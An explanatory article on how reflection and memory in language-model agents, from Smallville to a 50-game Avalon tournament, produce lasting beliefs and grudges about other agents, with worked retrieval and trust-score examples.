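# How reflection in language-model agents forms lasting beliefs about other agents

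## What are memory and reflection in a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions in an environment such as a simulated town, a game, or a company's software. Many of these agents keep a written memory. Some also reread it from time to time and add general conclusions, a step researchers call reflection. When agents interact repeatedly, some of these conclusions are about the other agents, and can affect how an agent treats them long after the events that prompted the conclusions.

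Suppose an agent runs a bakery in a simulated town and buys flour from another agent, Mara. On Monday, and again on Thursday, Mara promises a delivery and does not come. That night the baker's program prompts the language model to draw conclusions from recent entries in the baker's memory. The model writes "Mara is unreliable", and the program saves the sentence. A week later Mara walks in and offers flour at a good price. Whether the baker buys depends on the text the program then gives the model, which may contain the two missed deliveries, the sentence about Mara, both or neither. If it contains only the sentence, the model has no information showing that the sentence rests on two events, or that a flood had closed the bridge into town that week.

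This dependence on text follows from how language models work. A model handles one request at a time and keeps nothing afterwards, which is why *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), the source of a standard scheme for describing language-model agents, calls the models stateless. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's current developer documentation for its Claude models, tells programmers to send the full conversation history with each request. (A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.) A chatbot that seems to remember the start of a conversation is receiving it again every time. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as ordinary agents, points out that a model will not recall earlier commitments or preferences unless someone puts them back into the prompt,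 the text that the model receives.

Training gives a model general ideas about unreliable suppliers but no information about Mara. The baker can get her history only from stored text.

Some models now accept one or two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, give several reasons why agents still need a separate memory. Models tend to lose information in the middle of a very long prompt, and rereading the whole history on every turn costs money and time. Facts also go stale. If a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon, the system needs some way to handle the old entry. The same problem arises when a supplier who used to behave badly has improved.

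Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes an agent with memory using two rules. The first gives the action at step *t* as *a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ), where π is the language model, *x*ₜ the current input, *g*ₜ the agent's goals, and *R* the step that selects from the memory *M*ₜ. The second, *M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ), uses *U* to update the memory with the input, the action, its outcome *o*ₜ and any reward *r*ₜ. The model has access to memory only through what *R* returns. Du warns that one bad entry can do damage for many steps, because actions feed back into memory and memory affects later actions.

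### Observations, reflections and partner beliefs

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), which describes a simulated town of 25 agents. An observation is a stored record of one event the agent perceived, such as "Mara did not deliver on Monday." A reflection is a general conclusion that the agent draws from its stored memories and saves as a new memory. The agent keeps its observations, reflections and plans in one time-stamped list called the memory stream. Retrieval is the step that selects which of these memories enter the model's prompt before the agent acts.

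Park and colleagues added reflection because agents gave poor answers when they had only observations. In their example, a user asks an agent called Klaus to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. With only observations, Klaus picks Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he runs into most often but never really talks to. With reflections in memory, including that he cares about research and that Maria shares this interest, he picks Maria. The example is the designers' illustration and not a measurement, but it shows how reflection is meant to help an agent judge a relationship by more than the number of encounters.

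A partner belief is an agent's stored general judgement about another agent, either in words or as a score. A score that the agent updates after interactions is called a trust score. Partner beliefs and reflections overlap but are not the same. "Klaus is dedicated to his research" is a reflection but not a partner belief, because it is Klaus's judgement about himself. One of the townspeople, John Lin, starts the simulation with the partner belief that his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, but this is not a reflection because the researchers typed it into his memory.

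The raw record is the log of what a partner did, without interpretation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example, a prompt with one line per past round listing the agent's choice, the opponent's choice and the payoff. An agent's observations may be close to the raw record, but the agent can miss a move or describe it in biased language.

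An agent that keeps its raw logs can check its notes against them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a step called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a report on that article for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives an example from a video game. Claude had noted a building's position wrongly and kept going in circles because it relied on the note. It got past the spot after the dreaming step compared the note with the original session logs and rewrote it. The old logs were enough to correct the note because buildings stay where they are. A partner's behaviour may change, however, so a belief about it that matched the logs when the agent wrote it can become out of date.

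Contrary evidence is new behaviour by a partner that the stored belief makes unlikely. A grudge is a negative partner belief that keeps lowering cooperation after the partner's behaviour has improved. The baker holds a grudge if he still turns Mara away after she has delivered on time for a month, but not if he turns her away just after the second missed delivery. A stereotype is an expectation about an agent based on its group or assigned type rather than its own conduct, as when the baker distrusts another miller, whom he has never met, because Mara is a miller.

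Both words describe behaviour and imply no feeling. Park and colleagues similarly warn that their talk of agents doing things is shorthand and is not meant to suggest genuine agency. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on memory length alone, calling any agent that sees the last 80 rounds of a game a "grudge-holder" and any agent that sees only the last two a "forgiver". Whether a long-memory agent holds a grudge in the narrower sense depends on how it acts once its partner's behaviour improves.

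### Reflection about others and self-critique

"Reflection" has another common meaning in this literature, which is an agent's criticism of its own failures, as in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program adds that account to the prompt for the next try. The agent usually keeps one to three of these notes. With them it completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The notes typically concern the agent's own habits or the layout of the task. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a coding agent that notes, after three failures, that it keeps forgetting the case of an empty list.

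Reflection on a coding task works in nearly the same way as the baker's note about Mara, but the task stays the same on the next attempt, and running the code shows whether the lesson helped. Mara, however, can change between meetings and respond to how the baker treats her, and the environment doesn't show the baker why she failed to come.

Even under the easier conditions, self-critique can entrench an error. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined logs of Reflexion agents on the household tasks, focusing on the 50 task environments in which the agent had written at least one note. In 16 of them, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 named the right object. One agent, told to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the task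 at every attempt. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very old by now. The somewhat newer GPT-4o mini named the right object every time, so the wrong-object error depends partly on model quality. But any agent that rereads its own conclusions can perpetuate an error in the same way, because a false note included in the next prompt can lead it to write another false note.

### Three games

Most experiments on cooperation between agents use a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and these are the usual payoffs, with the row player's points first:

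| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) explains that any payoffs with the order T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the payoff for cooperating when the partner defects. In that experiment, as in many others, the model receives the payoffs and the last ten rounds as text and then picks its move.

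In a repeated game, defecting now can lose a player cooperation later. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good once δ reaches one half. The threat of a permanent grudge can therefore help sustain cooperation in theory, so an unforgiving agent is not necessarily badly designed. But if the other player defected by accident, or has since reformed, the grudge keeps both players at 1 point a round instead of 3.

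In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of a private sum to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their money and sharing in what the others gave.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a trust game in which one player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The second player receives three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. The first player profits from sending money only if the second returns more than a third of what they receive, so the amount sent directly measures trust.

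Some versions also let agents communicate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the same two agents never meet twice, and after each round both broadcast a message evaluating the other's conduct. An agent can then hold a belief about a partner based only on hearsay.

### Four separate claims

The worry that reflecting agents hold grudges contains four claims, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others:

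1. Agents form lasting beliefs about their partners.
2. These beliefs can be wrong.
3. They resist correction.
4. They matter more for cooperation than the events behind them.

Showing that an agent forms these beliefs mostly requires finding them in its memory and checking that the designers did not put them there, as they did with John Lin's good opinion of Sam Moore. An interview answer is not enough, because a model will produce an opinion of Mara on the spot when asked. That opinion becomes a partner belief only when the program stores it where retrieval can find it again.

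To show that an agent's belief is wrong, an experimenter needs a standard outside the agent. Scripted partners provide one, because anything an agent writes about them can be checked against the script. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs in the table above and pairs its models with four fixed programs: one always cooperates, one always defects, one moves at random and one copies the other player's last move. Reflection is at fault when a belief goes beyond the agent's own observations, but not when the belief is a fair reading of an unlucky sample. For example, "Mara is unreliable" may be false of Mara and still be a fair reading of two missed deliveries.

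Resistance to correction is harder to establish, since a sensible agent should not change its mind at once. Suppose reliable suppliers keep nine promises in ten, unreliable ones keep five in ten, and the baker at first considers both types equally likely. Two missed deliveries are 25 times as probable from an unreliable supplier (0.5² against 0.1²), so the chance that Mara is unreliable rises to about 96 per cent. Each kept promise then shifts the odds back by a factor of only 1.8, so she must keep six in a row before she is more likely to be reliable than not. The baker is therefore right to hesitate after three punctual deliveries, but not to keep refusing to trust her after twenty. (If suppliers can change type, recent deliveries should count for more and trust should recover faster.) A proper test needs a partner whose behaviour changes at a known moment, a standard for how fast the agent's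 opinion should change in response, and a comparison agent that sees the same events but writes no reflections.

Without that comparison, it is easy to blame the memory for failures it didn't cause. Dixit and colleagues found that the more an agent repeated its old notes, the longer it took to solve the task, with a correlation of 0.81. They then reran the 16 environments where the agent had got stuck, wiping its memory before every attempt. In two of them, the agent succeeded on the first attempt, where it had previously needed seven and eight attempts. In the other 14, it still failed all ten attempts, which they attributed to the difficulty of the tasks.

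Testing the claim that beliefs outweigh events requires the same kind of intervention, applied to both the note and the events. Missed deliveries lead the baker to write the note about Mara and may well also lead the baker to refuse to buy from her, so a baker who writes the note and then refuses might have refused without it. The experimenter has to change the note while keeping the events fixed, then change the events while keeping the note fixed, and compare the effects on behaviour. Liu and colleagues did something like the second test. In a trust game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, keeping the history the same length, and cooperation rose substantially in all five models. This shows that the content of the record matters, but their agents read the record directly and stored no reflections, so the result doesn't show how the effect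 of a written belief would compare.

Experiments that replace a list of moves with a sentence about the partner also need a control for wording, because the swap changes format and content together. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic character in two formats, one plain and one descriptive, and cooperation between two copies of the model fell from 98 to 23 per cent. Rewriting the game history as a table or a narrative had a much smaller effect, about 6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and no significant change for the other three models. Still, putting a neutral sentence of similar length and style in the same place would help to separate the effects of format and content.

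## How does reflection turn events into a belief about another agent?

A stored sentence such as "Mara is unreliable" comes from several prompts and calculations. The designer's choices at each step affect whether the agent writes the sentence and how often it later reappears. Park and colleagues developed the best-known procedure for the agents of Smallville, their simulated town, and several later systems adapt it.

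### Recording and rating events

At each time step, the game server sends an agent's program a list of the people and objects within a set visual range and what they are doing. The program stores this as plain sentences, such as that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria Lopez is drinking coffee while she studies for a chemistry test. Each record also includes when it was created and when the program last retrieved it.

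The program then asks the language model to rate the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. In Park and colleagues' examples, the model gave a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date.

Under this prompt, the model rates how poignant an event is, which is different from how much the event reveals about someone. By the earlier supplier figures, a missed delivery should shift the baker's odds by a factor of 5 and a punctual one by only 1.8, so it makes sense for the missed one to count for more. But the model doesn't have these figures, and its rating of emotional weight could exaggerate or miss the difference. The program also rates each memory only once, when it creates the record. If the baker learns on Wednesday that a flood has closed the bridge, Monday's missed delivery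 keeps its original rating.

### Choosing memories for the prompt

Smallville ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not take in an agent's whole memory stream at once. The program therefore gives every memory a score for the situation at hand:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The formula in the paper has a weight for each term, but the designers set all three weights to 1.

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every 138 hours, or just under six days. Because *h* is counted from the last retrieval and not from the event, an old memory's recency returns to 1 each time it enters a prompt.

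Importance is the rating from 1 to 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to a query, such as a question about Mara. To calculate it, the program uses a language model to convert both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It then treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine closer to 1 means the texts are closer in meaning.

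These three quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each with the formula (*x* − min)/(max − min), which makes the highest value among the memories 1 and the lowest 0. Rescaling can magnify small differences. Over Smallville's two days, unscaled recency could only fall from 1 to about 0.79, but the memory that had gone longest without retrieval still had its recency rescaled to 0. The program then fills the available space in the prompt with the highest-scoring memories.

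Other implementations score memories differently. LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, includes a version of the design called *GenerativeAgentMemory* that gives importance a default weight of 0.15. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from the simulation library Mesa-LLM, measures recency from when the event happened and leaves out relevance for now. Without relevance, the baker's program would select the same memories whether he was meeting Mara or the postman.

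### Writing a reflection

A Smallville agent reflects when the importance ratings of its latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. About 75 events rated 2, or 19 rated 8, are enough to trigger a reflection. An agent therefore reflects more often on a dramatic day, and each reflection follows fewer events.

The program first shows the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions it can answer from them. One example in the paper is "What is the relationship between Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez?" But the prompt doesn't require a question about another agent, so the baker would form a belief about Mara only if one of the model's questions was about her.

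The program then uses each question as a retrieval query, which can return earlier reflections as well as observations. It numbers the retrieved sentences and asks the model for five high-level insights, each followed by the numbers of the sentences that support it. For example, the model wrote that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, and it cited sentences 1, 2, 8 and 15. The prompt asks for five insights regardless of how much evidence there is, and it doesn't tell the model that it can say the evidence is insufficient.

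Finally, the program saves the insights in the memory stream, with pointers to the records they cite. From then on, it considers them alongside observations when choosing what to include in the prompt. The agent can also use insights in further reflections, building what Park and colleagues call trees, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract conclusions above them.

The pointers let a researcher trace a conclusion back to its sources, but the model may not receive them. In the example prompt for writing insights, the first statement is an observation that Klaus is writing a research paper. The second, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is one of his earlier reflections. Both have the same format, with no label to distinguish what Klaus saw from what the model concluded earlier.

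### Six observations of Mara

The baker's case shows how these steps could combine. Smallville's agents record what they perceive, and they can't perceive a delivery that doesn't happen, so this example assumes the baker's program adds an entry whenever promised flour fails to arrive. By Thursday evening he has six observations of Mara that the program has never retrieved. At ten o'clock the program runs a reflection, and one of the model's three questions is "Does Mara deliver what she promises?" In the table, the importance ratings and relevance values are hypothetical, and recency is calculated from the formula. The values are rescaled over these six records alone to keep the sums short.

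| Observation | Rating | Hours | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday: Mara delivers ten sacks on time | 2 | 158 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2. Monday: the promised flour does not arrive | 7 | 77 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.26 |
| 3. Tuesday: Mara phones to apologise and promises flour for Thursday | 4 | 61 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.53 |
| 4. Wednesday: Mara mentions that a flood has closed the bridge | 3 | 34 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
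| 5. Thursday: the promised flour does not arrive | 8 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 6. Thursday: Mara phones to apologise again | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.67 |

If all six sentences about Mara fit in the prompt, the model can take the flood into account. But the agent's memory stream also contains entries about customers, ovens and breakfasts. Suppose the only sentences about Mara that get in are the two about missed deliveries and the two about apologies. The punctual delivery is left out because it was routine and is now old, and the flood is left out because a sentence about a bridge has little in common with a question about promises.

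From the remaining four sentences, the model writes "Mara is unreliable (because of 2, 5)". This is a fair reading of those sentences, although the baker's memory contained the explanation. The model could also have written that Mara missed two deliveries this week, which would keep the number of failures and the period. But the instruction to produce high-level insights favours a statement about her character.

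The search also affects later searches. It resets the recency scores of the four observations it retrieved, while the scores of the flood and the punctual delivery keep falling.

### What the agent receives when it meets someone

When a Smallville agent notices another, the program runs two searches. One uses the query "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" and the other uses a description of what the observed agent is doing. The model summarises the results, and the program adds the summary to the prompt for deciding whether and how to react.

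In the paper's example, John Lin comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The summary given to the model describes Eddy as John's son, who has been working on a composition for his class and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. John decides to ask about the composition. Eddy's program then prepares a summary that describes John as caring and interested in Eddy's school work. If the baker's program did the same for Mara, the model might receive only a sentence about her reliability when the baker decides whether to buy her flour. The missed deliveries would have been rewritten twice, first into a reflection and then into a summary.

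A general sentence about Mara is also likely to rank higher in the search. A question about the baker's relationship with her is probably closer in meaning to "Mara is unreliable" than to "The promised flour does not arrive," though this depends on the embeddings. The paper doesn't report how often reflections rank above the observations they are based on.

The program writes this summary again for each encounter, but it stores a description of the agent's own character, occupation and feelings about recent progress, and updates that at intervals. A Smallville agent therefore has a collection of sentences about an acquaintance rather than a single fixed opinion, and different situations can bring up different sentences.

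That may be why some agents sound inconsistent, though the evidence is anecdotal. In one conversation in the paper, Tom Moreno tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam Moore, who is running for mayor, and considers him out of touch with the community. In another, he tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community and has a good chance of winning. Park and colleagues don't trace either remark to a stored reflection, and the model may have generated one or both opinions during the conversations.

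### Reflections accumulate

The Smallville paper and its appendices describe no step that revises or deletes a reflection, though the program does update other parts of the agent. When an agent decides to react to something, the program rewrites its plan from that moment on. Each agent also has a map of the places it has seen, which may go out of date while the agent is elsewhere. The program corrects the map when the agent returns.

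A reflection has no equivalent correction. If Mara delivers on time for a month, the model may write "Mara has become reliable", but the program stores this sentence beside the old one, and their retrieval scores determine which reaches the prompt. The pointers don't help, because the program never goes back to the cited records to check whether the conclusion still holds.

LangChain's reflection step also saves every insight as a new memory. Mesa-LLM keeps only 200 entries by default and drops the oldest when a new one arrives, so a belief can disappear because of its age, regardless of what the partner did.

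### What reflection added in Smallville

In the paper's example, reflection leads Klaus to choose Maria's company over Wolfgang's because he and Maria share an interest in research. His interview answers in the appendix don't match this. He says Wolfgang has helped him with his research over several conversations, and when asked whom he would like to spend time with, he names a third student, Ayesha Khan.

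In the evaluation, Maria Lopez was asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, she said she did not know what he liked, although they had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

Park and colleagues measured what each part contributes by running an ablation, a test that removes components one at a time. They interviewed agents about their knowledge of themselves, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections about themselves and others. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream. They then read answers to one question from each of the five categories, given by four versions of the agent and a human writer playing the same character, and ranked the five by how believable their answers were. The researchers converted these rankings into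 ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

The difference of 3 points between the first two rows is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Its size is hard to judge from the ratings alone, but their average is close to 25, TrueSkill's default starting value, which suggests that the researchers used the standard settings. If so, the answers with reflections would win about seven comparisons in ten. The paper also reports a difference of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom rows, but this calculation divides by the uncertainty in the ratings, which shrinks as more evaluators take part. The result is therefore a poor measure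 of how much better the answers were.

All four versions answered questions about the same two days, which agents with the full architecture had lived through. The version without reflections could therefore still draw on plans and conversations that reflections had influenced. Park and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. They did not rerun the town for each version because separate simulations would have diverged and been difficult to compare.

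The main limitation for partner beliefs is that the evaluators judged believability. Maria's answer about the birthday present is more believable than "I don't know" whether or not Wolfgang would like the software. The paper also gives one rating per version for all five categories together, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from questions about other people. The agents also played no social dilemma and were, if anything, too agreeable for one, so a grudge would have been hard to observe. For example, Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her Valentine's Day party, even when it didn't suit her interests, which the researchers attribute to the model's training.

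### Reflection in competitive games

Two later projects put similar agents into games with more conflict. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used Commons Harvest, a game from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot collection. Players collect apples on a grid and can zap one another out of the game for a few moves. A tree stops producing for good once someone takes its last apple. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues built a text game based on the television show *Survivor*, in which agents form alliances and vote one player out each round.

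| | Smallville | Commons Harvest | *Survivor* game |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent reflects | Importance ratings exceed 150 | After 30 observations, about three rounds | At the end of each round |
| Questions | Three, written by the model | Three, written by the model | Four, written by the designers |
| Conclusions | Five | Three | Five |
| Can it revise old reflections? | No such step described | No such step described | Yes |

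In Commons Harvest, the observations are close to a raw record of events. A typical one is that a certain player took an apple from a certain position. Every memory gets an importance of 10, so a surprise attack has no more weight in retrieval than the growth of an apple. Reflection also starts after a fixed number of observations, regardless of how dramatic they are.

The action prompt contains the ten most recent reflections, whatever their subject. The agent writes three reflections every three rounds, and a game can last 100 rounds, so a judgement that another player is greedy would drop out of the action prompt after about ten rounds unless the agent wrote it again. The judgement could last longer in the agent's plan, because the prompt for a new plan includes the old plan and recent reflections. The designers used GPT-3.5 for most steps and the stronger GPT-4 for choosing actions, so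 generally one model wrote a conclusion and the other acted on it.

In the *Survivor* game, the designers' four questions make agents think about their partners. After every round, agents have to identify its key partnerships and predict which alliances or betrayals will come in the next one. These questions suit an elimination game, but they probably also lead agents to write about betrayal more often than Smallville agents, whose questions come from their own recent records.

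Thudium and colleagues also let the model either write a new insight or update an earlier one, because they thought conflicting reflections could confuse the agent when a later search returns both. For example, "Mara is unreliable" could become "Mara was unreliable during the flood". The model must still identify when new evidence calls for an update.

### Separate entries for each partner

The same *Survivor* agents also have a component called Impressions, which stores an agent's view of each of the other players outside the main memory. The program creates an impression when two agents first meet and updates it at least once per round. The program waits between updates so that new memories about the player can build up.

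An impression includes the other player's point of view as well as their trustworthiness. In the designers' example, Claire has met Jimmy, and the model has to infer how he sees the world, the game and Claire, and what she should keep secret from him. This is an attempt to give agents theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else thinks and knows.

Unlike the Smallville design, a design with one entry per partner lets the program find the entry by name and update it directly. It doesn't need a search, which might return an outdated sentence or none at all. But if the entry is wrong, there is no other sentence about the partner to contradict it. How well an update corrects the mistake depends partly on whether the model is given the original events again or only its previous impression.

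To test the new components, Thudium and colleagues ran 23 games with eight agents each. In each game, two agents had only impressions, two had only a separate module for setting goals, two had both and two had neither. The four groups finished in similar positions on average (p = 0.48). All eight agents reflected, so the experiment can't show what reflection contributed. A player's finishing position also doesn't show whether its impressions were accurate, since a shrewd player can still lose a vote.

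One transcript from the game shows how an agent's stated reasons for a decision can leave out an event. Three players are left, Akua, Marisol and Jamal. While Akua is in the same place, Marisol suggests to Jamal that they vote Akua out, and Jamal agrees that Akua is a threat. The program stores conversations in the memories of bystanders, so Akua should have a record of the plot. Akua votes against Marisol, but doesn't mention the plot as a reason. She says instead that Marisol has been quietly building alliances and looking for a hidden idol, which protects its owner, and that Marisol's subtle approach could make her a threat in the final. This fits the pattern in which a general judgement about a player informs the decision but the event itself does not, though a model's stated reason may differ from what produced its choice, and the transcript doesn't include the memories that entered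 the prompt.

Even when instructed to disagree, these agents tended to compromise as a conversation went on. The agreement then entered their memories and changed how they saw the other players. In this game at least, a few friendly words were often enough to change an agent's belief about a partner. Thudium and colleagues list the resulting frequent changes of mind about allies as a limitation.

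### Numerical trust scores

A designer can also store a belief about another agent as a number. Mosquera and colleagues propose, but did not build, a reputation system in which a language model periodically compares each agent's actions with the agreements it has made and returns a score that all agents can see. A newcomer would then learn about a bad partner without having to deal with it first. However, a mistaken score would lower every agent's trust at once, while a mistaken reflection affects only the agent that holds it unless that agent passes the judgement on.

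The score in that proposal is still a model's judgement, just in a shorter form than a sentence. Ordinary arithmetic can also do the updating. A simple rule is

new score = old score + *a* × (outcome − old score)

where the outcome is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one, and *a* sets how fast the score moves. Suppose the baker starts with a score of 0.5 for Mara and *a* is 0.3. Friday's delivery raises the score to 0.65, Monday's failure lowers it to about 0.46, and Thursday's lowers it to 0.32. Mara then needs four punctual deliveries in a row to get above 0.8. With *a* at 0.1, she ends the week at 0.45 and needs ten.

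The designer can therefore choose and test how quickly the agent forgives, whereas in a written reflection that depends on the model's wording and on retrieval. But the rule uses only three of the baker's six observations. The apologies and the flood don't affect the score unless the designer adds a way to excuse failures outside Mara's control.

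## Do agents form beliefs about each other that the evidence does not support?

Mara missed two deliveries, so the baker had some grounds for calling her unreliable. Researchers can test whether agents also form beliefs without such grounds by placing them among partners who are all alike. There is then little evidence to support a lasting judgement that one partner is more honest or more able than the rest. Two experiments come close to this setup. In one, five copies of the same model play a game with randomly drawn secret roles. In the other, simulated office workers all have the same chance of success at every task.

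Agents in both experiments came to treat or describe their partners as different. It is less clear that they went beyond their evidence. If nobody has told an agent that two colleagues are equal, and it sees one succeed five times out of five and the other three times out of five, it has some reason to prefer the more successful one.

### Fifty games of Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five agents play 50 consecutive games of *The Resistance: Avalon*, a party game of hidden loyalties. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at a low reasoning setting and kept the names Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve throughout.

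Three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are but has to hide it. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly play "success" or "fail". Good players must play success, and a single fail card makes the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions to win, but it still loses if an evil player, the Assassin, correctly guesses who Merlin is.

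The program draws new roles for every game, so a player who was evil in the last game has the same two-in-five chance as everyone else of being evil in the next.

After each game, the program reveals all roles. Each agent then writes a short assessment of its own play and a note on every other player's "playstyle or patterns". The agent starts later games with its last three self-assessments and all its accumulated notes on the others. Ellawela calls these notes observations, but they are closer to what Park and colleagues call reflections, because the agents are prompted to describe patterns rather than events.

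Ellawela counted how often 15 words for character or behaviour appeared in the notes. The table gives the three most common words for each player over all 50 games and the number of positive words (such as "trustworthy", "solid" and "safe") each had received by game 20.

| Player | Most common words | Positive words by game 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | straightforward (29), cautious (25), trustworthy (21) | 76 |
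| Diana | subtle (35), straightforward (25), quiet (16) | 63 |
| Charlie | subtle (38), straightforward (25), cautious (23) | 49 |
| Bob | subtle (28), straightforward (27), cautious (26) | 42 |
| Eve | cautious (26), subtle (25), quiet (25) | 29 |

Ellawela's reading of the 38 mentions of "subtle" in notes about Charlie as a consistent reputation seems too strong. Four agents write about Charlie after each game, for a total of about 200 notes, so at most a fifth of them contain the word. Notes about Diana mention it only three fewer times. Alice stands out much more clearly, with only 9 mentions in the whole tournament.

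The agents also used their notes in their arguments. A search of the discussions for phrases like "last game" and "tends to" found 105 references to past behavior, about two per game. In one, from game 3, Bob suggested sending Alice and Diana because both "tend to play pretty straightforwardly early", though he had played only two games with them.

Ellawela tested whether reputation affected choices by comparing the two players with the most positive words at game 20, Alice and Diana, with the two who had the fewest, Bob and Eve. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana received 150 places on approved missions, 45.6 per cent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve received. Leaders can pick themselves, so Ellawela also compared the pairs without those choices, and the difference was still 38 per cent.

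### Why Alice and Diana?

Luck with roles probably explains some of the gap in early reputations, but not all of it. In the paper's breakdown of "straightforward" by role, which covers Alice, Bob and Eve, agents applied the word to them 71 times after games in which they had been good and twice after games in which they had been evil. A player who was good in most of the first 20 games would therefore have collected more praise. Ellawela doesn't report how often each player was good, but by chance the luckiest of five players would typically be good in about 15 of those games and the unluckiest in about 9. If praise were in proportion to good roles, the top player would have about 1.6 times as many positive words as the bottom one. The actual ratio was 2.6.

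Chance differences in the players' early roles would not justify their reputations. If Alice was good in 15 of the first 20 games, she still had only a three-in-five chance of being good in game 21, so a leader who picked her for her past roles was making a mistake. But if Alice and Diana happened to be good more often in games 21 to 50, leaders may have picked them for sound reasons, based on how they behaved in the current game. Comparing only games in which the players had the same role would help show whether this happened.

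After games in which the player had been evil, agents used "subtle" 16 times for Bob, 16 times for Eve and 3 times for Alice. Luck in role assignment could explain this difference only if Bob and Eve had each been evil about five times as often as Alice, which is practically impossible with random roles. Either Alice played evil differently, or the other agents kept describing her in terms they had already written down.

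She may well have played differently, because copies of a model behave alike only when they receive similar text, and after a few games each of these agents had its own notes. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* is an early study of how copies diverge in this way.

In that 2024 paper, agents that shared one model and began with no personality or memories received different messages depending on where they stood, and developed different personalities. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in a simulated social network of 50 the accumulated memories of others. Across 20 pairs, this moved the recipient's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than swapping their character descriptions did.

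If Alice's self-assessments recorded that openness had worked, and she went on playing openly, then "straightforward" was an accurate description of her. To test this, the experimenter could make a similar swap halfway through the tournament, exchanging Alice's and Bob's self-assessments but leaving everyone else's notes about them unchanged. If the self-assessments shaped the two players' styles, agents that judge by conduct should soon start to call Bob the straightforward one.

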